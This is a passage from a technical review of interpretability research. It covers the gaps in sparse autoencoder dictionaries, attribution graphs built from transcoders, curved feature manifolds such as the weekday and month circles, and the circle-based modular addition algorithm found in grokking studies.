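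The researchers had direct evidence that these 12 million latents fell far short of a complete set. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had a latent depended closely on how often it appeared in the training text. The chance passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. By this rule, a dictionary needs around a billion live latents to be likely to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. The researchers expected that extracting every feature from every layer with their methods would take much more computing power than training the model.

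A reconstruction can represent a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. The frequency rule may also reflect the dictionary more than the network. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on text similar to Sonnet's training data, so they could not tell which data set produced the rule. If the dictionary's data did, rare concepts could have their own features in the network that the dictionary had too few examples to learn.

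### Why larger dictionaries have narrower latents

As dictionaries grow, general latents often split into specific ones. A single San Francisco latent in the smallest Sonnet dictionary corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a later Anthropic model, completes with the word "during". A general latent for saying "during" would have been active on all twelve, but no latent was, and the latents became less general as the dictionary grew.

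In a related failure called absorption, a specific latent takes over part of a general one. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a latent for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. Such a latent can appear even if the network has an ordinary feature for all US cities.

Suppose a network represents "US city" along a direction u and "New York" along a direction v, where u and v are perpendicular and have length 1. Boston activates only the first feature, while New York activates both, each with value 1. One dictionary has a latent along u and another along v. A second dictionary has a latent along u and another along u + v, scaled to length 1. The u + v latent can reconstruct New York alone, with a value of √2.

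| Input | Charge with latents along u and v | Charge with latents along u and u + v |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | λ | λ |
| New York | 2λ | 1.41λ |

Both dictionaries rebuild the activations perfectly, but the second has the lower loss. Its first latent does not activate on New York, so it stands for "US city except New York". A rule that limits the number of active latents also favors the second dictionary, which uses one latent for New York instead of two. If there are enough latents to give every city its own, training can drop the general one, which results in splitting.

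Both failures can therefore come from the training objective, and neither is evidence that the network lacks the general feature. But a better objective might not produce a single correct level of detail. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that networks have interpretable concepts at several levels of abstraction, which a flat dictionary cannot represent together. They worked around this by grouping related latents by hand, which is slow and probably loses information. They mention Matryoshka autoencoders, which arrange latents in a hierarchy, as a possible solution.

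### Scores that nearly random directions can match

Researchers usually judge a dictionary by how well it rebuilds activations, how well its latents match their names and how useful the latents are for detecting or editing concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether high scores on these measures show that a dictionary has found the right directions.

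The first experiment used artificial activations whose features were known. A 100-dimensional layer held 3,200 features along random directions, with 20 active on an average input. Four kinds of autoencoder were each given 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at once. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. (Cosine similarity is the dot product of two directions after scaling both to length 1.) JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders did similarly badly, whereas TopK recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK then recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, almost all of them common ones.

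TopK succeeded when features were equally common, so the activations contained enough information to find the directions. The other three failed because of their training. This test may be harder than a real layer because it has one active feature for every five dimensions, while a typical dictionary from the same paper has one active latent for every 14. But it is also easier because its features occur independently, whereas real concepts tend to occur together.

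For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with three controls that kept some directions at or near their random starting values. They trained the autoencoders, each with 73,728 latents, mainly on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. One control fixed every decoder direction, and another fixed the encoder directions. The third, called soft-frozen, let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its starting value at 0.8 or more.

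The soft-frozen dictionaries scored almost as well as the ordinary ones, explaining 79% of the variance compared with 85%. When a language model used the names of latents to predict which passages would activate them, its accuracy was 88% for the soft-frozen dictionaries and 90% for the ordinary ones, where guessing gives 50%. On a test of whether an edit could change "Paris is in France" to "Paris is in Japan" without changing the language of Parisians, the soft-frozen dictionaries sometimes scored higher.

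However, a cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves a lot of room for learning. Gemma's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A decoder direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting value and still reach 0.6 with a feature orthogonal to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The soft-frozen dictionaries could therefore align with real features much better than random directions would, even though they stayed close to their random starts.

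When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the decoder completely, explained variance fell to 58% and the editing score fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. But the fixed decoder matched the ordinary autoencoder, at 0.70, on a test that predicts a concept from the single best latent. They explain that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance.

Names are also weak evidence about decoder directions because they describe when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. The encoder could still learn in both decoder controls. When the encoder was instead fixed with random directions, only about 30% of latents had names that predicted their activity with more than 70% accuracy, though that is still a substantial number of convincing names.

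Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method. They suggest requiring new designs to beat the frozen controls by a wide margin. They did not test transcoders, so their figures do not apply to circuits built from transcoders.

### From a catalogue to a circuit

Most of the computation from one latent to another passes through the MLPs, where it is hard to trace. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda) explains that each latent is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so circuits that include all of them become too large to analyse.

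A transcoder avoids the individual neurons. It takes the input to an MLP and learns to produce the MLP's output as a sum of a few directions, so that its latents stand in for the whole computation. Ameisen and colleagues used a version called a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads from one layer but can write to that layer and all later ones. The estimate for the MLP at layer L is

ŷ_L = the sum of a_i × d_(i,L) over all latents i in layers up to L

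where a_i is the value of latent i and d_(i,L) is its writing direction for layer L. They trained such transcoders with up to 10 million latents on a small 18-layer language model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The Haiku dictionary was about as large as the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet, but it covered every layer instead of one.

Replacing every MLP with its estimate and leaving attention unchanged produces a replacement model. The largest replacement for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues included only prompts on which the original was correct but less than 80% confident. This removed easy tokens, on which the two models would presumably agree more often, but also tokens that the original got wrong.

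Errors in one layer affect the next, so to study a particular prompt, the researchers added back whatever each estimate had missed on that prompt. They also fixed the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values from the original run. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. These adjustments guarantee the match, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

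The adjustment makes it possible to break down the input of every latent into separate contributions. Apart from the latents' own thresholds, everything in the local model is linear, so an earlier latent s contributes to a later latent t the amount

a_s × w_st

where w_st adds up all the linear routes from the writing directions of s to the reading direction of t. An attribution graph displays these contributions as arrows. Its nodes are the active latents, the tokens of the prompt, the possible outputs and the missing parts of the estimates, called error nodes. Even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues removed the least influential nodes, which typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by 20%.

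### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku adds small numbers along several routes at once. In their graph for 36 + 59, latents for the approximate size of the two numbers lead to latents for a sum near 92. Latents for the last digits, 6 and 9, lead to a latent that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, which leads to latents for a sum that ends in 5. The approximate sum and its last digit together determine the answer, 95.

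The intermediate step for 6 and 9 is necessary because a single latent cannot detect a sum directly. A latent adds one contribution from each number and is active when the total is positive. Suppose a latent is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions in different pairs, so together they add up to the same positive amount, and at least one of them must be positive. A latent that is active for every pair with the sum 5 will therefore also be active for some pair with a different sum.

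To test the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of groups of latents in the original model. When they reversed the latents for the final 6, the digit route collapsed, the size route was mostly unaffected, and Haiku output 98. This seemed to fit the graph, since 9 + 9 also ends in 8. By the same reasoning, reversing the latents for the final 9 should have produced 92, but Haiku output 91. These results strongly support the separation of the two routes, but they also show that the graph does not predict the exact output of every intervention.

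With addition, the researchers could also check their names for latents against all 10,000 problems with numbers from 0 to 99, which is rarely possible. They found many mistakes in the names they had based on ordinary text. For example, they had thought the latent for a 6 and a 9 was for sums ending in 5. They expect names to be less reliable in areas such as refusals, where nobody can list all the possible inputs.

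### How well the graphs describe the original model

The graphs predict the effects of single latents fairly well. Ameisen and colleagues removed latents from the original model and compared the effects on later latents with the influence that the graph assigned to them. The rank correlation was 0.72.

The local model is less reliable for tracing a change through many layers. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the local and original models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew with each layer. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations better but did not fix this, and by some measures they were worse, which is a good reason not to treat reconstruction as a measure of faithfulness. The researchers suspect that the discrepancies arise partly because the local model, unlike the original, does not rescale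 the activations after a change.

The cross-layer design may also make the graphs less faithful. In a prompt about Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven steps, all through latents for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with latents in the first layer. This made the graph easier to read but hid a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforce each other. If the original model has this loop, the simpler graph misrepresents the model's computation.

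Anthropic's researchers estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, and the examples they published came from the successful quarter. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have since replicated and extended the work. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) introduced a library for finding circuits with attribution graphs.

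### Attention and silent latents

Many graphs fail because they take the attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved between positions but not why. Language models continue the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally" by finding the earlier "Aunt" and copying the word after it. When Ameisen and colleagues traced this prompt in Haiku, the graph showed only that the model output "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. Researchers had already explained this behaviour in small models with older methods, so the graph explained less than earlier work had.

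The gap is more serious when nobody knows the mechanism in advance. The researchers asked Haiku which year the Second World War ended, gave it three options, and traced its answer, B. The graph led back to the letter B next to the correct option, but did not show how the model identified that option as correct. The researchers searched by hand and found three latents that were active on correct answers, and intervening on these latents had an effect. They could only guess at how attention used them.

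This failure comes from the method, since nothing in the network requires researchers to hold attention fixed, but it may be hard to repair. An attention head compares pairs of positions, so a full account would have to consider pairs of latents, whose number grows with the square of the number of latents. A single attention behaviour may also be spread over several heads.

The graphs also leave out inactive latents, even when their inactivity explains the answer. Haiku has latents that represent being unable to answer a question, and other latents suppress them when the model recognizes a name. To explain why the model makes up an answer, one has to know why the first group was inactive. The researchers found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. This method works if someone already suspects what to compare, but tens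 of millions of latents are inactive on any prompt.

### From single prompts to the whole model

An attribution graph describes the causes of one output, but a complete map must hold for every input. Transcoders may offer a way to get from such graphs to a complete map, because part of the connection between two latents is the same on every prompt. This part is the dot product of the later latent's reading direction with the sum of the earlier latent's writing directions for the layers in between.

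Interference makes most of these fixed connections hard to use. All the latents share the residual stream, so two latents can have a strong connection even if they are never active together, in which case the connection has no effect on the model. Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a latent for saying the name of a game, and many had no clear relation to games. The list made much more sense when they weighted each connection by how strongly the two latents were active together.

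But this weighting hides an important kind of connection, in which one latent always prevents another from becoming active. Because the two are never active together, their connection disappears from the list. The weighting also changed the ranking far more than removing interference would require, since some extremely weak connections ended up near the top. And the fixed connections leave out everything that passes through attention.

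For addition, the researchers obtained a more general map by considering only latents that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 problems. Most connections between these latents made sense. For example, latents for saying a number that ends in 5 received input from the latents for 6 and 9 and for 7 and 8. Interference causes less trouble in a narrow area because fewer unrelated latents are involved. This approach might produce good maps of many separate areas, but someone would have to choose the areas, and the maps would omit connections between them.

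### What remains in the error nodes

Ameisen and colleagues use the term "dark matter" for whatever the transcoders fail to reconstruct. It appears in the graphs as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no inputs, so a path traced back to one stops there. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with 88 latents active on an average token. The largest for Haiku had an error of 21.7%, with 235 active.

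Error nodes affect more of a graph than these figures indicate, because a path from the prompt to the output can meet an error at any step. In a representative graph from the 10-million-latent transcoder, 61% of the influence on the output came from prompt tokens and the rest from error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37% came from prompt tokens. A more lenient measure, which gives credit for partly explained nodes, was about the same for both, at 80% and 78%.

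These errors are spread unevenly across inputs. In the Sonnet dictionaries and in the artificial layer of Korznikov and colleagues, the missing directions mostly belonged to rare concepts. Errors can also dominate on unusual inputs, which a complete map would have to cover. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malicious software, using scrambled capital letters and misspelled words, the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the cause of the refusal.

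Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but Ameisen and colleagues found diminishing returns. If the frequency rule from Sonnet holds more generally, each tenfold increase in live latents reaches concepts only ten times rarer. More varied training text might help with scrambled requests, since the transcoder was probably trained on few of them.

Part of the error may instead come from assuming that every feature is a single direction. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite plausible that some features are manifolds, smooth curves or surfaces along which a quantity varies. A sparse dictionary can only approximate a curve, using many separate latents that each cover a short stretch. If so, some of the splitting and dark matter would reflect the shape of the network's representations, and adding more latents would lengthen the dictionary without revealing the curve.

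## Features that form curves instead of straight lines

A language model could represent temperature with a single direction v, adding t × v to the activations when a text is about a temperature of t degrees. The activations for different temperatures would then form a straight line. They could instead lie on a curved manifold, in this case a bent path. Similar temperatures would still have similar activations, but the activations for freezing, mild and hot weather would not lie on one line.

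The simplest closed curve is a circle, whose points are

(r cos θ, r sin θ)

One number, the angle θ, determines a point on the circle, but the circle spans two dimensions. One number also determines a point on a helix, which spans three. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel et al., 2026) distinguishes the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on a shape from the number of dimensions the shape spans.

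### Which claim the curves contradict

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent concepts as directions, but researchers use the name for claims of different strength. The weakest claim is that many concepts correspond to directions that a dot product can read, and curved features don't contradict it. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) describes the strong version as the claim that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line and that the activations are a sparse sum of these representations.

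Engels and colleagues dispute only the first part. They propose that activations are a sparse sum of features that may each have several dimensions, in subspaces that are nearly at right angles. Bhalla and colleagues write a similar model as

x = the sum of f_i(m_i) over all active manifolds i

where m_i is a position on manifold i and f_i(m_i) is the vector that this position contributes. If every manifold is a straight ray, the model reduces to the strong hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues use it to reason precisely and do not claim that real networks satisfy it. Even a circle is linear in one sense, because it lies in a flat plane and two dot products are enough to read a position on it.

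Any point in a plane is the sum of two one-dimensional parts, so counting a circle as one feature instead of two requires a reason. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent, such as latitude and longitude, or parts that are never active together, such as breeds of dog. A circle of radius 1 does not split in either way. If its first coordinate is 1, the second must be 0, and if the first is 0, the second must be 1 or −1. Rotating the axes does not change this, since the circle looks the same from every angle. Real activations never meet these definitions exactly, so the researchers replaced the definitions with scores. They acknowledge that the scores are purely statistical, so a high score does not show that the network uses the feature.

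### The circles for days and months

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find such features. If an autoencoder covers a circle with many latents, neighbouring latents will have similar directions. The researchers therefore grouped latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, reconstructed activations from one group at a time, and looked at the resulting points.

In GPT-2-small, they found the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century, each arranged in order around a circle. In Mistral 7B, a larger model, they found circles for days and months. Their scores helped them make a shortlist but were not enough to identify the circles. Among 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents, those for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, and another way of combining the scores ranked the months 105th.

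The researchers then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They trained a probe to find the plane in which the activations for the starting day form a circle. To make the model treat Monday as Friday, they moved the activations to Friday's point in that plane and set everything outside the plane to its average over all the prompts. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answers' scores almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activations with those from a prompt with the new starting day. When they also varied the distance from the circle's centre, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle.

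These experiments show that later layers read the starting day from the circle, but not how the model gets from that day to the answer. It could still look up the answer in a stored table.

A circle can also exist in a model that cannot do the task.

| Model | Days (49 prompts) | Months (144 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Random guessing would get 7 of the prompts about days right and 12 of those about months, so GPT-2 does no better than chance, even though its circles are clean. It may use the circles for something else, but it does not use them for this arithmetic.

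### Whether the space between two days means anything

A curve has points between the days, which matter only if the model uses them. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that Mistral might. "Very early on Monday" moved its activations a little towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved them towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduces these shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but explains them differently. Clock times moved a day at most 6.3 degrees around the weekday circle, where neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. For prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the researchers also moved the activations halfway towards the next or previous day, which changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. A step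 of the same size outside the circle's plane, along the direction that separates late from early, changed it by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day almost entirely outside the weekday circle.

Uncertainty between two days did not fill the gaps between them. When a prompt said that a flight leaves "usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activations stayed close to one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle. In natural text, most of the days' apparent spread around the circle came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this common shift, seven separate clusters remained.

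They conclude that the model has seven discrete states arranged in a circle. As further evidence, they moved the activations round the circle at an early layer, and the output changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly between days. They caution that nobody fully understands what causes such plateaus. They also point out that days are themselves discrete, so a quantity like colour might behave differently.

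### Circles made by words that occur together

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for circles of features. It argues that a network may have twelve separate one-dimensional features, one per month, and arrange them in a circle because the months occur together in a circular pattern.

The earlier toy models of superposition mostly used features that occur independently, so interference was just noise. If features are correlated, interference can help. Suppose a network places the months at 30-degree steps around a circle of radius 1. The dot product of two neighbouring months is 0.87, and that of two opposite months is −1. If a text mentions December and January, each raises the reading of the other, which is useful because the two often occur together. If it lists all twelve months, their directions sum to zero. A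 text about December would therefore raise the reading of a "Christmas" feature placed near December, but a full list of months would not.

Prieto and colleagues tested this on realistic data by recording which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage of about 20 lines from Wikipedia. They trained a small autoencoder, of the same kind as in the earlier toy models, to compress these lists of words. With 1,000 dimensions, the learned directions for the months formed a circle. They found the same shape in the raw word counts without using any network, so the circle came from the text. A linear decoder recovered 98% of the variance of the months, although none of their directions were at right angles.

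For rarer words, context can contribute more to reconstruction than the word's own signal. The autoencoder could barely reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input. In real passages containing "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction 81% of the time. The ReLU and a negative offset prevented most false positives in similar passages without the word.

Sharing directions also requires smaller weights. Keeping features apart and filtering out the noise takes roughly one unit of squared weight per feature, while sharing takes one unit per dimension. Common training methods penalize large weights, which favours sharing. When more dimensions were available, the months no longer formed a circle, and their directions moved closer to right angles with one another. Such circles therefore depend on both the text and how tightly the network has to compress its features.

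Other curves appear without any correlation in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to judge the relative position of pairs of American cities, such as whether Seattle is north-west of Denver. No pair appeared twice, so no cities were correlated, yet two linear probes recovered a map of the country, including cities the probes had not been trained on. Keeping only the directions for the two coordinates lowered accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them lowered it to 22%, about the same as guessing among four quadrants. Prieto and colleagues call such features value-coding, because the network represents a number and the shape follows from its values, and call features that only record whether something is there presence-coding.

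To distinguish the two explanations, they compare the shape with how often the features are active together. Correlation cannot explain the shape if the features do not occur together in a matching pattern, but if they do, both explanations remain possible. This is the case for days and months in language models, where the words occur together in a circular pattern and the models also use the circle to answer calendar questions. The circle could begin as a by-product of the text, and later layers could still learn to use it. The toy model also differs from a language model in that it compresses a whole passage at once, and the passage may mention several months. A language model may rarely need to represent more than one month at a single word.

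### What a sparse dictionary does to a curve

Bhalla and colleagues describe three ways in which a sparse autoencoder can represent a manifold. In compact capture, a small fixed set of latents spans the subspace that contains the manifold, and the same latents are active at every point. Two latents are enough for a circle if their values can be negative. In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch of the manifold, so different points activate almost entirely different latents. In dilution, which lies between the two, many latents cover overlapping stretches, and no small set accounts for the whole manifold.

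To see when each occurs, they mixed 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space, with four shapes in each sample. Compact capture worked best when the autoencoder could use about four latents at a time. The shapes shattered when it could use fewer latents and became diluted when it could use many more.

Five kinds of autoencoder, trained on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B with up to 65,536 latents, showed dilution when tested on manifolds for quantities such as years, ages, temperatures and colours. The share of a manifold's variance that the latents explained kept rising well after the number of latents matched the manifold's number of dimensions. On the manifold for years, most of the autoencoders learned some latents that track the last digit, and so are active every ten years, and others that track the decade. On the temperature manifold, according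 to Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a latent named for cold weather is active at one end and a latent named for extreme heat is active at the other.

Each of these names is correct for its stretch of the curve, but in other cases the names don't reveal that there is a curve. Goodfire found a curve in a language model that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", with "door" at one end, "car" further along and "wire" at the other. A sparse autoencoder reconstructed it with 23 latents. The automatically generated names for these latents included words beginning with "Hor", the token "Horde" in fantasy games, the sides of triangles, and party labels in legal opinions. None of the names mentioned rhyme or sound. Goodfire did not report moving a word along this curve to see whether the model's rhymes changed, so the example doesn't show that the model uses the curve.

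Dilution could explain why two dictionaries for the same model often contain different latents. Bhalla and colleagues compared different kinds of autoencoder and found little agreement between individual latents. On a particular manifold, however, the dictionaries agreed closely about which points were near one another. Maps that differ in their latents may therefore still agree on the curves, which is encouraging for uniqueness. But any dictionary that reconstructs activations accurately must preserve their shape, so some of the agreement about nearby points was guaranteed.

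### Putting the pieces back together

If a dictionary has broken a curve into pieces, researchers have to find out which latents belong together. Engels and colleagues used cosine similarity, which can miss some groups because latents that belong together may be at right angles. This can happen with two latents that span the plane of a circle, or with two that lie on distant stretches of the same curve.

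Bhalla and colleagues instead use the pattern of which latents are active at the same time. They set s_i to 1 if latent i is active and to −1 if not, and fit an Ising model, which physicists first used to describe magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(the sum of J_ij × s_i × s_j over all pairs + the sum of h_i × s_i over all latents)

The number h_i accounts for how often latent i is active overall. The number J_ij measures the direct link between latents i and j after accounting for the other latents. It is positive if they tend to be active together, as in compact capture, and negative if one tends to exclude the other, as in shattering. A strong link, whether positive or negative, suggests that two latents belong to the same manifold, so the method groups them together.

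On nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature, these links separated the groups clearly, while cosine similarity did not. The test was small, and the researchers had used labels to choose the latents. Without labels, the method recovered manifolds in Llama for temperature, colours and political bias, and one nobody had been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts. Bhalla and colleagues still call such regrouping unreliable, because a latent involved in several manifolds makes the links less clear. They regard it as a workaround until there are dictionaries designed to find manifolds.

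They also prove that compact capture is possible under certain conditions. Suppose a manifold lies in a k-dimensional subspace and exactly k latents in the dictionary span this subspace. If every pair of latents in the dictionary has a cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1), and the reconstruction error is small, then an ideal decoder represents the manifold with those k latents and a comparably small error.

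These conditions are hard to meet. The limit on cosine similarity is 1/3 for a circle and 1/7 for a manifold that takes up four dimensions. The latents for "US city" and "New York" in the earlier example of absorption have a similarity of 0.71, so one such pair anywhere in the dictionary would violate the condition. The theorem also assumes that the right k latents exist, which is most of what researchers want training to achieve. It applies to a decoder that selects latents one at a time by search, whereas a trained autoencoder computes them all in a single step. The results for Llama show that dictionaries trained in the usual ways do not reach compact capture.

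### Steering along the curve

The shape of a feature affects how well one can steer with it. To move from activations h_0 to activations h_1, the usual method follows the straight line

(1 − t)h_0 + t h_1

as t goes from 0 to 1. Manifold steering first converts both ends to positions u_0 and u_1 on a fitted curve s, and then follows

s((1 − t)u_0 + t u_1)

If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart. The midpoint of the straight line between them is only 0.22 from the centre, where the model's activations for days don't normally lie. The midpoint of the shorter arc is on the circle, halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday.

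Goodfire demonstrated the difference on a network that predicts the next frame of a simple video game in which a car drives through a valley. The network's activations for different positions of the car form a curve. When the researchers moved the activations along this curve, the car in the predicted frames moved smoothly over the hills. Moving them in a straight line garbled the frames. Where the line crossed another part of the curve, the car jumped to the position represented at that point.

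*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) found similar jumps in Llama 3.1 8B on questions about days, months, letters and ages. The probability moved from each answer to the next in order along the curve, but jumped between answers that are not neighbours along the straight line. For ages, the correlation between distances in the activations and distances in the model's output probabilities was above 0.99 when measured along the curve, but only 0.36 in a straight line.

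Steering along a straight line can also change properties that the experimenter wanted to keep fixed. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studied how a Llama model represents the mean of a normal distribution. Steering the mean from 300 towards 700 in a straight line also made the distribution wider, while steering along the curve kept its width about the same. In tests on artificial surfaces, *Curveball Steering* (2026) found that the advantage of a non-linear method grew with the curvature.

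But smooth steering does not prove that a feature is continuous. Wurgaft and colleagues intervened at layer 28 of Llama's 32 layers, where the activations translate almost directly into the answer scores. When Gupta and colleagues steered the same prompts at layer 2, the output changed in steps. The car example is better evidence for continuity, because the car can be anywhere in the valley and each point on the curve gives a sensible frame.

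Most manifold steering also requires researchers to know the quantity in advance. They have to label the examples, average the activations for each value and specify whether the values form a loop or a line, as Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) explain in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*. Their method needs neither labelled averages nor a prescribed shape. It matched or improved on earlier methods in some respects, but they tested it on the same four kinds of question, about days, months, letters and ages.

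### Counting curves

A map made of manifolds would have fewer and larger units. One entry for the rhyming curve would replace 23 latents and show what they have in common. But each entry would have to contain more, including the shape of the curve, the subspace it lies in and the value at each point.

It is unclear how to count these units. The weekday circle could count as one unit, because the days have an order and models use their positions on the circle, or as seven, because nothing seems to lie between one day and the next. Bhalla and colleagues say the word "manifold" is used partly by convention and partly in hope, since nobody has shown that the curved structures in real networks meet the mathematical definition.

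Even the shape of a single feature can be hard to determine. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) compare candidate shapes such as lines, circles and clusters. For each shape, they calculate how far apart the labelled examples would be if the feature had that shape, look for a projection of the activations that reproduces these distances, and measure the mismatch on new examples. Different shapes often had such similar scores that the team needed statistical tests to choose between them.

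The shape that best fitted the dates also changed with the question. It was a circle when the prompt was about which of several events came first, and a set of separate clusters when the prompt was about who was born in a particular season. A complete map would therefore have to describe how the model reshapes a feature for each task, because a single fixed shape for each quantity would miss this change.

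Researchers also can't tell how many curves they have missed. Engels and colleagues could not explain why they found so few interpretable ones. There might not be many, most might have more than two dimensions, the grouping method might be too weak, or the researchers might not have recognized what they saw. Researchers could count the London boroughs missing from the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet because they had a full list of boroughs to check against, but no such list exists for the curves in a language model.

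## Cases where the shape of a representation revealed the algorithm

In a few cases, researchers have worked out both the shape of a representation and the steps the network uses to compute with it. These cases are the best evidence that geometry can lead to a map of a computation.

### Adding numbers by adding angles

Modular addition wraps around to zero at a fixed number, as on a 12-hour clock, where 7 + 8 = 3. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to do this with 113 numbers instead of 12, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorized these pairs and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it learned to solve nearly all of the others. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

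The network had learned to place the numbers on circles. On a 12-hour clock, the number a has the angle θ_a = 30a degrees, and a network can store it as the point (cos θ_a, sin θ_a). The angles for 7 and 8 are 210 and 240 degrees. They add up to 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90 degrees, the position of 3.

The network holds only the coordinates of the points, so it has to add the angles indirectly, using two trigonometric identities:

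cos(θ_a + θ_b) = cos θ_a cos θ_b − sin θ_a sin θ_b

sin(θ_a + θ_b) = sin θ_a cos θ_b + cos θ_a sin θ_b

The coordinates are (−0.87, −0.5) for 7 and (−0.5, −0.87) for 8. The first identity gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The point (0, 1) is at 90 degrees. To read off the answer, the network takes the dot product of this point with the position of every candidate c, which gives the score

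cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c)

The correct answer, 3, scores 1. Its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbours would be only 3.2 degrees apart, and an answer off by one would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. The network therefore used five circles. Consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 steps of 3.2 degrees apart, depending on the circle. If all five circles have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the next number up scores about −2.

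Nanda and colleagues checked this account against the weights. Using ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each circle, they reproduced the matrix that converts neuron activations into output scores, and the error was below 0.55% of the matrix's size. The sines and cosines of the sum explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the activations along these directions.

They also tested it by changing the network. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed simple formulas made from the sines and cosines of a single circle. Replacing these neurons with their formulas increased the loss by 3% but did not change the accuracy. Keeping only the five circles in the output scores lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise. When they removed the ten directions from the activations, the network did worse than random guessing.

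The account also explained grokking, which had not been used to develop it. Throughout training, Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network performed with only the five circles and without them. The network gradually came to rely on the circles between about 1,400 and 9,400 training passes. Performance on new pairs jumped only afterwards, when the penalty on large weights removed what the network had memorized.

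This is close to a complete map of a small network, but it has gaps. The other 79 neurons fitted the formulas less well, and the formulas describe what the neurons output without deriving it from each neuron's ReLU. A map based on the embedding alone would have included a sixth circle that later parts of the network barely used.

### The same circles with a different algorithm

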